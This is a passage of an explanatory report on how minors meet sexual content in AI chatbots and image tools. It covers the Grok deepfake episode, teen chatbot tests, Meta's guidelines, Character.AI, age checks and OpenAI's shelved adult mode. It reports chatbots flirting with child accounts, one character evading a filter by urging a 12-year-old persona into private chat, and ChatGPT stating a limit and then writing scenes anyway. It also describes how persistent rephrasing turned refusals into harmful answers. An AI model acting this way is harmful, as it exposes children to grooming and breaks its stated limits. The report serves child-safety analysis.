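Blocking sexual outputs after training also damages a model's handling of related concepts. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) studied this in CLIP, the model that many image generators use to interpret prompts. An earlier method, Safe-CLIP, had trained CLIP to treat each unsafe caption like a particular safe one. This made CLIP safer, but reduced its accuracy by 22% on pictures it hadn't been specifically trained to classify.

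Yousaf and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to how unsafe captions were paired with safe ones. In one example, the unsafe caption described a gun on a table next to a child, and the safe caption paired with it described a cake on a table next to fruit. Training on many such pairs distorts what CLIP has learned about tables, children and cakes. Yousaf and colleagues instead matched each unsafe caption with the safe one closest in meaning, here a child sitting at a table with food. This recovered up to 8 points of the lost accuracy with about the same safety, but a substantial loss remained.

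### Why erasure can't guarantee that an illegal image is gone

Suppose a developer discovers after release that the training data contained an abuse image. Write $A(D)$ for the model that results from training on dataset $D$. A removal procedure $U$ is exact if the repaired model is statistically the same as one that never had the image $x$ in its data:

$$U\big(A(D), x\big) \sim A\big(D \setminus \{x\}\big).$$

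Removing one image's effect from a trained model is very hard. The image changed the parameters slightly at one step, and every later step started from those changed parameters. Its effect is now mixed with the effects of millions of other pictures, so nobody can simply subtract it. The reliable way to remove it is to train again from scratch without the image, which Kale and colleagues call the gold standard but also prohibitively expensive.

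Approximate methods are meant to achieve a similar result for less money. Many erasure methods work from a written description of the concept and never use the image. They make certain outputs less likely, which is useful, but they don't identify what a particular image contributed. Kale and colleagues write that such methods give only probabilistic guarantees, and argue that CSAM requires strict ones.

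Testing can't prove that a training image has stopped affecting a model's outputs. A thousand clean outputs show that the model rarely produces sexual content in response to the prompts tested, but the image may still influence its responses to other prompts. For CSAM, the law also forbids testing a model by trying to generate it.

### Checks on the finished result

The last safeguard checks what the user is about to see. The output is the best evidence to check, because filtering by prompt requires predicting what the model will produce. Stable Diffusion's safety checker works this way, blacking out images it classifies as unsafe. However, the check adds a delay and happens only after the service has used computing time to generate the output. A chatbot's reply normally appears word by word, so the service must either hold it back until the check is complete or risk withdrawing text the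 user has already read.

Users of an open model can also switch off this check, but for a closed model it is probably the most valuable safeguard, because it can catch unsafe pictures regardless of how they came about. It still misses any that its detector fails to recognize. If a company uses the same detector to measure how many unsafe pictures get through, it will miss those pictures again, so its reported results will always look excellent.

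### The Grok images of January 2026

The best-known failure of these safeguards involved Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (now called SpaceX Super Intelligence). The fullest account is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026).

Grok's image model, Grok Imagine, had been available since July 2025 and was better than its predecessor at preserving a real person's face. On December 23 and 24, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the social network X, including pictures that other people had posted. Users could also ask Grok's account on X for an edit in a thread, where the result was public by default. Within days, people were using Grok to make large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women, and some of children. xAI says it began investigating on December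 28.

Estimates of the number of images vary. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, put the total at about 3 million sexualised images between December 29 and January 8, including more than 23,000 showing children. News reports gave 1.8 million for roughly the same period. Not every sexualised picture of a child meets the legal definition of CSAM, so the 23,000 figure is not a count of illegal images. The commissioner took no position on the numbers but concluded that such material was present, which the companies did not deny. xAI said it had no reliable way to count the harmful images made in its separate Grok app and website.

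Product settings seem to have mattered more than training data. A model that could make these pictures had been in use for months, but the surge began after a new button appeared. AI Forensics, another non-profit, found that over half of the Grok images it sampled from the last week of December contained people in minimal clothing. By mid-January the share was close to 10%. Two weeks is too short to retrain a large image model from scratch, so new restrictions, and perhaps less interest from users, must explain most of the drop.

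xAI first stopped non-paying users from making or editing images. On January 15, X said it had taken measures to prevent Grok's account from creating intimate images of people, according to Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator. But people could reach Grok in three ways: through that account, through a chatbot built into X, and through the separate app and website. A restriction on one did not automatically apply to the others. In June, Wired still found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes (realistic fake pictures of real people) on Grok's website, as Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported.

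The companies blamed "adversarial users" who had got around the safeguards, and told the Canadian commissioner that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate. The commissioner disagreed, because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. In June 2026 he found that both companies had broken Canada's privacy law by using people's pictures for sexualised deepfakes without valid consent. He accepted that they had since added several layers of safeguards, but they had not shown that these worked, and he recorded the complaint as "not resolved".

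The commissioner recommended that X suspend the function until it had proper safeguards, but he cannot compel the company to do so, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026). xAI accepted some of his recommendations, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*.

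In Britain, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in October, without a finding, and had narrowed to X's duties to protect people from illegal content. The investigation covers Grok only as part of X. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom cannot investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images because the Online Safety Act does not cover that kind of generation.

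Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection law in November 2026 (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, Associated Press). Virginia alleges that xAI left out safeguards that most large developers use and marketed a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity. It also alleges that Grok's published system prompt included the instruction to "assume good intent" and placed few limits on sexual content. The state argues that restricting images to paying users merely made the abuse profitable. No court has tested these claims. The company says that it acted promptly to tighten its protections and that it reports offenders to the police.

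According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), the European Commission was also still investigating in early December. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its services every year, and Vergnolle found that none of its three reports had mentioned Grok. She also notes an accusation, so far unproven, that xAI trained Grok on CSAM. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people, took effect the same week.

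## How minors encounter sexual content in general AI systems

Children and teenagers mostly use the same chatbots and image tools as adults. In a 2026 survey, 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot, according to *ChatGPT for Teens*, a product assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families.

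Minors can come across sexual content in these products in several ways:

- They ask a sexual question and get an answer.
- A chatbot turns an ordinary conversation sexual.
- They role-play with a character that acts as a romantic partner.
- An image tool returns or creates a sexual picture.
- A web search or a homework answer includes sexual material by accident.

A 15-year-old may need an answer about contraception, but a chatbot should never make sexual advances to a child. A test that only counted sexual replies would treat both as failures. It would also give a perfect score to a product that refuses to discuss puberty. Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how often a product with parental controls blocked harmless requests, as well as how often it let harmful material through. They tested a child's account in seven risk areas, including pornography.

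### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. It applies a set of instructions, classifiers and interface settings to ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds, and is not a separate model. OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid first-person sexual role-play with anyone under 18, even if it is not explicit.

The institute tested ChatGPT on teen accounts in July and early August, then ran the same prompts again after the launch, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts. In both rounds, ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, explained its limit and changed the subject. Its advice on puberty, coming out and friendships was generally suitable for the age group.

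The institute nevertheless rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk", and news coverage focused on that rating, for example in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The rating rests mainly on failures unrelated to sexual content. The institute tests for five severe harms, one of which is sexual exploitation. ChatGPT fell short on three of the others because it too often failed to direct teenagers to help when they described suicidal thoughts, disordered eating, or signs of psychosis or mania. A parent who saw only the rating could easily misjudge how the product handles sexual content. OpenAI disputed the findings, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

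The testers found that ChatGPT turned down openly romantic statements but answered as if it were the tester's partner when a tester accused it of cheating or offered to buy it clothes. These replies were not explicit, but OpenAI had promised that ChatGPT would not use romantic language with teenagers. In violent role-play, ChatGPT sometimes stated a limit and then wrote the scene anyway. The institute did not report this happening with sexual scenes.

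The perfect record on sexual role-play has limits. The testers did not try image generation, voice or group chats, and they used only accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area. They could also have missed rare failures, and a teenager who registers as an adult may never get the teen protections.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* page discloses that the institute's funders include makers of some of the products it rates. That might be a reason to distrust a favorable rating, but this rating was the worst on the institute's scale.

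### The 49 harmful answers

In another October 2026 test, 49 of ChatGPT's 120 first answers to simulated 13-year-olds were harmful. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Harm (then called the Center for Countering Digital Hate), which also estimated the number of sexualised Grok images.

*Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how researchers set up four teen accounts on the free version of ChatGPT, in the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada, and linked each to a parent's account. From October 13 to 16, they asked the same 30 questions on each account, starting a new conversation every time. Ten questions were about eating disorders, ten about substance abuse, and ten about suicide and self-harm.

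None of the questions was about sex, so none of the 49 answers counted as harmful for being sexual. The researchers called an answer harmful if it could enable one of those three kinds of behaviour or made it seem normal, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026). Readers could understandably think the study covered sexual content, because the group's announcement also mentioned lawsuits over Grok's sexualised images of children (Newsroom America, *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds*, 2026).

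In the second half of the test, the researchers returned to the 71 answers they had judged safe and spent up to 20 more minutes on each, often giving the question an innocent-sounding purpose. Of these conversations, 49 (about 69%) then produced a harmful answer, bringing the total to 98 of 120, or 82%. The rate may differ for sexual requests, which ChatGPT may refuse more firmly, but the result shows why a first refusal is weak evidence that a long conversation will stay safe. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that the group had not applied the method consistently to other companies' products.

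### Meta's written rules

ChatGPT's rules forbid romantic role-play with minors. Meta's rules once allowed some of it.

In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots had engaged in sexual role-play with test accounts registered to minors. People familiar with the decision told the paper that Meta had made an exception to its ban on explicit content for romantic role-play. Meta called the tests manufactured and said that, over a 30-day period, sexual content made up 0.02% of the replies its chatbots gave to users under 18.

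That is one reply in 5,000, which sounds negligible. But a teenager who gets 50 replies a week gets 2,600 a year, and if the sexual ones were spread evenly, the chance of at least one would be

$$1-(1-0.0002)^{2600} \approx 41\%.$$

They were probably not spread evenly. A small number of teenagers in long romantic role-plays may have received most of them, which would mean that fewer children were affected but each was exposed to far more. Meta's figure also presumably leaves out children who had registered as adults.

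In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document on what behavior staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, which ran to more than 200 pages. It allowed chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation, but not to describe sexual acts to a child in role-play. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the passages allowing such conversations were erroneous, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

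The document shows that several departments considered whether Meta's chatbots could flirt with children and wrongly decided that this was acceptable. It also said that acceptable replies weren't necessarily ideal, so it doesn't show that Meta wanted this behavior. But a contractor following the guidelines would have had no reason to mark a flirtatious reply to a child as bad.

In August 2026, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its safeguards for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those for AI chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

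### Character.AI

Character.AI is an app where people talk to invented characters, many of them created by other users. The characters keep to their roles, so one created as a boyfriend is meant to be romantic. Character.AI is therefore a different kind of product from ChatGPT, but for years teenagers could use it freely.

For *AI Companions Decoded*, Common Sense Media worked with experts from Stanford School of Medicine to test three companion apps, Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. It found that these products "easily produce harmful responses including sexual misconduct" and concluded that companion apps are not safe for children.

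Two other child-safety groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, published a larger test in 2025. Adult researchers used accounts registered to children and talked to 50 characters for a total of 50 hours. They recorded 669 harmful interactions and classed 296 of them as grooming or sexual exploitation, about one every ten minutes. The researchers were trying to find harmful interactions and did their own scoring, so an ordinary child would probably encounter them less often, but even a tenth of that rate would be unacceptable.

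One of these conversations is now in a court file. According to Brinsa, a character playing a 21-year-old kept making sexual advances after the researcher had said she was 12. When the platform's filter blocked one of his messages, he continued to pursue her by urging her to move to a private chat, much as a human groomer might have done.

In the best-known lawsuit, a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son had killed himself alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had drawn him into a sexually abusive relationship, as PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* recounts. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, so her claims did not go to trial.

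Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats in November 2025 and filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* also reports the filing. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Its court papers list high costs first and then "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Lawsuits may have contributed to the failure, but the company doesn't present them as the only cause.

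The bankruptcy has also put users' old chats up for sale. They are part of the main package, along with the app, its models and the user accounts. The first bidder offered $10 million on condition that the chats could be transferred without asking users for consent again. Several states told the court that minors had used the platform without adequate age checks from 2022 through 2025. In November the two child-safety groups sent the judge their report, and he ordered the appointment of an independent privacy reviewer.

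Neither Brinsa nor the company says that a buyer would train models on the chats. If a buyer did, conversations in which a character made advances to a child could influence the next model. Age labels would do little to help remove these conversations, since many of the children had probably registered as adults, and a filter for explicit words would miss advances that used none.

### Pictures, searches and homework

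Minors may view sexual images made with AI tools, make them or appear in them. Some image generators sexualise women and girls unprompted, so a teenager who makes a harmless request can get a sexual picture. Products also differ in how much sexual content they let through. Common Sense Media found that Grok failed to identify teenagers and that explicit material was "pervasive" on it.

A teenager can also use such a tool on somebody else's photo. A Common Sense Media survey of teenagers, published in July 2026, found that sexual deepfakes often involve friends, former partners and classmates. If the person shown is under 18, a sexual deepfake can be AI-generated CSAM, even if another child made it as a joke. Keeping explicit images away from young viewers would not help that victim, because classmates may share the deepfake outside the AI product.

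Accidental exposure through web search works differently, because a chatbot with a search tool copies text from web pages into its prompt and then writes an answer from it. If a child looks up a slang word or an ambiguous name, some of those pages may be pornographic. Whether sexual content reaches the child depends on the search engine's filter, how the model summarises the pages, and any check of the finished answer.

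Homework can legitimately lead to sexual material. A biology question may be about reproduction, and an assigned novel may contain a rape. A chatbot that left these out would answer badly, so the right test is whether the answer suits the pupil's age and goes no further than the question.

There is very little evidence on how often minors encounter sexual content by accident in general AI systems. The Youth AI Safety Institute gave ChatGPT many homework assignments with web search switched on, but these were geometry problems and a history essay, which were unlikely to bring up sexual content. A useful test would ask a chatbot thousands of ordinary questions from real pupils, including some with double meanings, and count the unsuitable answers.

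### How many minors use chatbots for romance or sex

Surveys cover companionship and romance much more often than sexual talk. Common Sense Media (2025) reports that three in four teenagers use AI for companionship, but this figure includes emotional support and does not measure romance. The organisation's 2025 survey report *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* found that a third of teenagers had used AI companions for social purposes. This figure is also too broad, because it combines romantic interaction with friendship, role-play, emotional support and practising conversation.

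The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, came closer in *Hand in Hand* (2025). In its survey of about 1,000 high-school students, 19% said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI. Reports of this finding sometimes make it sound as if one student in five had done so, which is a mistake. Suppose each student answered for themselves and five friends, and that friends are no more alike than strangers. The share $t$ who had really had such a relationship would then satisfy

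$$1-(1-t)^6 = 0.19,$$

which gives a $t$ of about 3.5%. Friends do tend to be alike, which would push the figure up, but students may also have had many more than five people in mind, which would push it down.

Even an exact figure would not show how many students use chatbots for sexual content. A student may call a chatbot a girlfriend without ever talking about sex with it, and another may use one for explicit stories without thinking of it as a relationship. Teenagers may also hide their use of chatbots for explicit stories, even in an anonymous survey. Chat logs would be better evidence, but only the companies have them, and the companies don't always know which users are minors.

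### What is known about harm

Research on pornography is much older than research on chatbots, and its results can't be assumed to apply to them. *Adolescents and Pornography* (Peter and Valkenburg, 2016) reviewed 20 years of studies and found that teenagers who used more pornography tended to have more permissive attitudes to sex and more stereotyped beliefs about men and women. They also reported more casual sex and more sexual aggression, as perpetrators and as victims.

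The two reviewers concluded that the evidence did not support firm claims about cause. Many of the studies questioned teenagers only once, so they can't show whether pornography changed them or whether teenagers who were already different sought out more of it. Heavier users were also more likely to have troubled families, which could explain part of the link. Researchers can't ethically run an experiment to settle the question, because it would involve showing pornography to children.

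The evidence on sexual chatbot conversations is weaker still. It consists mainly of lawsuits, parents' accounts, experts' opinions and tests by adults posing as children. A lawsuit gives one side of one case, and some lawsuits involve suicides, which usually have several causes. Tests by adults can show what a product does but not how it affects children, because no child takes part.

A chatbot could still do more harm than a video because it responds to the child, remembers what the child has told it and can keep pressing after the child refuses. The Character.AI conversation resembled grooming more than watching pornography, and the child-safety groups classed it as grooming. A child might learn from such conversations that a refusal is negotiable. This effect has not been measured, but it is plausible enough to justify not exposing millions of children to the risk.

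Better studies are possible. When Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chats, many teenagers lost a product they had been using, on a date they did not choose. Researchers who had surveyed the same teenagers before and after the ban could have compared heavy users with light ones, although the heavy users might have moved to another app. Following a large group of teenagers for several years, with permission to study their chats, would be slower but more convincing.

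Blocking too much can also do harm. A teenager who is ashamed to ask a parent about an infection or an unwanted sexual experience may ask a chatbot first. If the chatbot refuses because the question contains sexual words, the teenager may go without help. The puberty and coming-out answers in the ChatGPT test suggest that a product can refuse sexual role-play and still answer such questions.

### How far training data is the cause

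A language model can learn sexual vocabulary from novels and health pages, so a model trained without any pornographic pages could still make sexual advances to a child.

The clearest example is the reply in which ChatGPT took on the role of a partner and accused the user of cheating. Such an accusation contains no sexual words, and thousands of ordinary novels and film scripts include one, so no sensible filter would remove them all. The reply is unsuitable because the user is 13, a fact that appears nowhere in the training data.

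A rough formula helps to compare the causes. Let $N$ be the number of replies that minors receive, $s$ the share of the model's draft replies that are sexual, and $c$ the share of those that the safeguards stop. The number of sexual replies that reach minors is then

$$E = N \times s \times (1-c).$$

If $s$ is 1% and $c$ is 99%, one reply in 10,000 is sexual. If better filtering of the training data halved $s$, the rate would fall to one in 20,000. If the company instead allowed romantic role-play and $c$ dropped to 50%, the rate would rise to one in 200, fifty times the original rate. If it kept minors out altogether, $N$ would be zero. These numbers are invented, and real safeguards overlap in more complicated ways, but the example shows that a rule or product decision can easily outweigh a large improvement in the data. Even $s$ depends partly on post-training and on the role the chatbot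 has been given.

The documented cases are consistent with this. Meta's problem was partly in a document that the company could change by deleting a few passages, although the models would then have needed some retraining or new instructions to match. Character.AI offered romantic characters to users who included children, then closed open-ended chats to minors without cleaning any dataset. Neither case is a controlled experiment, since outsiders know little about either company's training data. The ChatGPT test doesn't isolate the cause either. ChatGPT refused sexual role-play both before and after the teen version arrived, but the first-round accounts were already teen accounts with some protections.

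Training data matters more in some of the other routes. Filtering it can reduce the nudity an image generator can show a child. For text, the data probably affects how explicit a conversation becomes once the rules have failed. It may also explain why role-play drifts towards sex. In many love stories, attraction grows and the plot overcomes one character's reluctance. A model trained to predict the next word will tend to continue a romantic scene in the same way. This pattern is just as common in novels with no explicit scenes, though.

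Fine-tuning data deserves more suspicion than the original web crawl. A company that trains a companion app on its most popular conversations could teach the model to flirt, because users who enjoy flirting stay longer and write more. Even if this dataset is much smaller than the crawl, it could have more influence on how the chatbot treats a child.

Companies have generally built children's chatbots from their adult products rather than from scratch on text with no sexual content. *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) reports that when Common Sense Media tested Google's chatbots for under-13s and for teenagers, both appeared to be adult versions with some extra safety features. The organisation counted this against them, and a separate model may well be better for young children. For teenagers it would have a serious drawback, because a chatbot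 trained on no text about sex would probably handle a 14-year-old's question about contraception as badly as Rathi and Radford's filtered models handled health questions.

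## Age checks, teen versions and adult modes

A company's rules for minors protect only the users it recognises as minors. Age assurance means estimating or verifying a user's age. Every method lets some minors pass as adults and treats some adults as minors, and the more reliable methods usually need more personal information.

### Five ways to establish a user's age

Self-declaration means the user types in a date of birth. It barely affects privacy, but a child can get an adult account by entering an earlier year.

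A company can predict a user's age from their behaviour, using data it already has. OpenAI began rolling out an age predictor for ChatGPT in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists its inputs as how long an account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the age they stated. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of conversation. Users don't have to upload anything, but the company has to analyse the habits of both adults and children.

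The worst error an age-prediction system can make is to classify a minor as an adult. OpenAI's system at one point did this with about 12% of minors, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. The 12% figure may be out of date, and neither of OpenAI's two explanations of the system gives an error rate.

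Face estimation tools guess a person's age from a selfie. The best public figures come from a trial that the Australian government funded before it banned under-16s from social media. The trial report, Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), gives the share of people of each age whom the tools let through.

| True age | Passed a check for 13 and over | Passed a check for 16 and over |
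|---|---|---|
| 12 | 63% | 25% (everyone under 13) |
| 13 | 76% | 38% |
| 14 | 90% | 59% |
| 15 | 94% | 73% |
| 16 | 99% | 86% |
| 17 | 99% | 91% |

Nearly three-quarters of 15-year-olds passed as 16 or over, even after the testers excluded two vendors from that figure for consistently poor performance. The rates at which the tools wrongly rejected 16- and 17-year-olds are uncertain, because the trial's table implies 13.9% and 8.7% but its text gives 8.5% and 2.6%.

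Ordinary imprecision doesn't explain the figure for 15-year-olds. Their average age is about 15.5, and the standard deviation reported for this group is 2.9 years. If the guesses were spread evenly around the true age, the share at 16 or over would be about

$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{16-15.5}{2.9}\right) \approx 43\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The actual share was 73%, so the tools either tend to guess too high for teenagers or had lenient settings.

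The usual remedy is a buffer. A service for adults might accept anyone who looks 21 or older, refuse anyone who looks under 15 and send everyone in between to another check. That stops most minors, but many young adults have to show a document. Even a wide buffer lets some errors through. NIST, the US standards institute, tests how often algorithms wrongly pass someone as looking at least 25. The lowest rate in May 2026 was 1.7%, give or take a percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

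The errors also differ between groups. The Australian testers found more false passes among people with darker skin. Biometric Update cites British Home Office figures showing an average error of 4.6 years for girls from sub-Saharan Africa, while the best systems in the Australian trial were off by about 1.4 years overall. The loss of privacy can be small, because most vendors in the trial kept no images and two analysed them on the user's own device.

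The Australian Government concluded from the full trial, which covered more than 60 technologies, that age assurance is effective. Electronic Frontiers Australia (EFA), a digital-rights group, objected that "private, efficient and effective" was an aspiration and did not describe every method tested. EFA has the stronger case on face estimation when the age limit falls in the teens, because a tool that easily tells a 10-year-old from a 30-year-old may be nearly useless for telling a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old.

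Identity documents give an exact date of birth. A minor can borrow an older sibling's card, so checkers often compare its photo with a live selfie. Document checks probably shut out adults who have no valid document or won't share it more often than they let minors through, but these sources give no measured rate for either error.

The privacy risk of document checks is easier to show. In 2025 hackers stole data from a contractor for the chat platform Discord, which may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The Record quotes Discord as saying the contractor used the photos to review appeals about age. Some users had therefore probably submitted their IDs because a less intrusive check got their age wrong.

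ChatGPT users who want to prove their age do so through Persona, an outside company that asks for a selfie, an ID or both. OpenAI says it receives only a date of birth or an age estimate, and that Persona deletes the images within seven days. In February 2026, researchers found nearly 2,500 of Persona's files publicly accessible online. The files indicated that the company offers 269 kinds of check, some of them against watchlists. In *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026), Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, said the files were front-end code already on every user's device and not a vulnerability. He added that the 269 checks are options and that a client would not necessarily need them all. His explanation of the files is reasonable, but users still have to trust that Persona deletes their images.

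Parental accounts rely on an adult who knows the child's age. Parents who link their account to a teenager's on ChatGPT can change some settings and set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, but cannot read the conversations. This intrudes less on privacy than an ID check, although OpenAI does alert parents in certain emergencies. It fails mainly when the parent never sets it up or the child opens a second account.

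### What the errors mean for 100 million users

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 10% of them minors, and its age predictor correctly identifies 90% of the minors but mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. One million minors are then treated as adults. The teen version has 13.5 million users, of whom 4.5 million, or a third, are adults.

The company could make the predictor more cautious. If it caught 97% of minors but misjudged 15% of adults, only 300,000 minors would pass as adults, but 13.5 million adults would get the teen version. That may be acceptable if the teen version is nearly as useful as the ordinary one, but much less so if every misjudged adult has to send a passport photo to get the ordinary one.

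An adult mode can require a second age check only from people who request the mode. Suppose the original age predictor missed a million minors, and 300,000 of them request adult mode along with 10 million adults. If an ID check stops 95% of those minors, 15,000 still get access, and 10 million adults have shown an ID to a contractor.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) puts the error rate in OpenAI's internal tests at about 10%. A single error rate doesn't separate minors classified as adults from adults classified as minors. In the example above, a predictor that classified everyone as an adult would also be wrong about 10% of users, but it would identify no minors.

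### Teen versions

OpenAI places users in ChatGPT for Teens if they state an age from 13 to 17 or if its age predictor estimates that they are under 18. The prediction can override a date of birth the user gave earlier, and it can change after months of use as an adult. When OpenAI is unsure, it uses the teen version. Adults placed in the teen version can keep using it with the restrictions or verify their age to remove them. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were stuck in the teen version and saw the check as an invasion of privacy. The law requires age verification in some places, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, which describes a separate process for Italy.

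The teen version restricts more than explicit material. OpenAI says in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that the chatbot should avoid romantic language and should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The product also warns teenagers before they upload private or sensitive images, which may help keep intimate pictures off company servers.

These rules have worked well against direct requests for sexual role-play but less well against indirect romantic prompts, as the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests showed. They don't apply to a teenager whom the age predictor misclassifies as an adult.

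Google offers teenagers a version of Gemini with added filters. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats. Meta said in October 2025 that its AI replies to teenagers would follow the standard of a PG-13 film. In January 2026 it announced that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. Such a pause removes the risk of a character flirting with a teenager, but only for users Meta has identified as teenagers.

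### OpenAI's plan for erotica

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, citing the principle "treat adult users like adults". Critics immediately attacked the plan, and Altman replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

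OpenAI first scheduled ChatGPT's adult mode for December 2025, then for early 2026. By then it planned to let users have explicit text conversations but not generate explicit images, audio or video. All eight members of OpenAI's council on wellbeing and AI warned against the feature because they thought it could make people unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way to use it. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The member was thinking of users who had killed themselves after growing attached to the chatbot.

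OpenAI delayed its adult mode again at the start of March 2026, and later that month the Financial Times reported that it had shelved the plan indefinitely. Investors thought the feature would bring in too little profit to justify the risk to the company's reputation, and some employees doubted that it fitted OpenAI's mission. There had been talk of dropping the project for good, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. OpenAI said it would wait for long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment.

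OpenAI's engineers also found it harder than expected to make models write sexual content reliably after earlier training had taught them to avoid it. When the engineers used datasets that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out, according to The Next Web. This account is second-hand and gives no figures, but it is plausible because collections of erotic writing often include such scenes. A developer who wants a model to write some kinds of erotica and not others therefore needs much finer labels than "explicit" and "not explicit".

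In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

### What other companies allow adults

xAI has been the most permissive of the large American developers. In the summer of 2025 it introduced a flirtatious animated companion and a "spicy" setting for images. It later restricted sexualised pictures of real people, after the scandal of January 2026.

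Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy prohibited sexually explicit content, including erotic chats, and required users of the company's own chatbot to be at least 18. Google's generative AI policy at that time prohibited content made for pornography or sexual gratification but allowed exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. Meta banned explicit content, with an exception for romantic role-play.

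These policies depend partly on what each company sells. A company that sells companionship may lose many of its customers if it refuses erotica, while one that mainly serves programmers and offices loses little.

### Whether adults should have access

The main argument for adult access is autonomy. Erotic writing is lawful for adults in most Western countries, and a company that refuses to help with it substitutes its own taste for the user's. The refusal also affects people with other purposes, such as a novelist revising a love scene or a patient asking how to resume sex after surgery. People who want erotica can get it from smaller companies, which may be less careful about age and privacy.

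The examples from art and health are good reasons to avoid crude refusals, but they don't require an adult mode. Google makes exceptions for such content while prohibiting material meant to arouse. The case for allowing erotica for its own sake has to rest on autonomy, which is a strong argument when the only person affected is a consenting adult.

Opponents reply that minors will get into adult modes. If OpenAI had relied on an age predictor that missed 12% of minors, about 12 million of its roughly 100 million weekly teenage users could have passed as adults. This is a strong objection to using prediction alone, but it's weaker against a mode that requires an ID. Requiring an ID would, however, create a list of people who had asked for erotica, and a leak of that list could do great damage.

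Better age checks would not reduce the risk of users becoming dependent on chatbots. OpenAI's own employees warned of compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content and the displacement of real relationships, according to The Decoder. Nobody yet knows how common these effects would be. A ban on explicit text would only partly address them, because a chatbot can encourage someone to fall in love with it without writing anything sexual. If dependence is the main worry, rules on how a chatbot expresses affection probably matter more than rules on erotica.

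### Laws on chatbots and minors

In the United States, states have moved faster than Congress. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, reports nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them that they are talking to an AI and that they should take breaks. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Because these duties depend on what the operator knows, the law gives operators little reason to find out users' ages.

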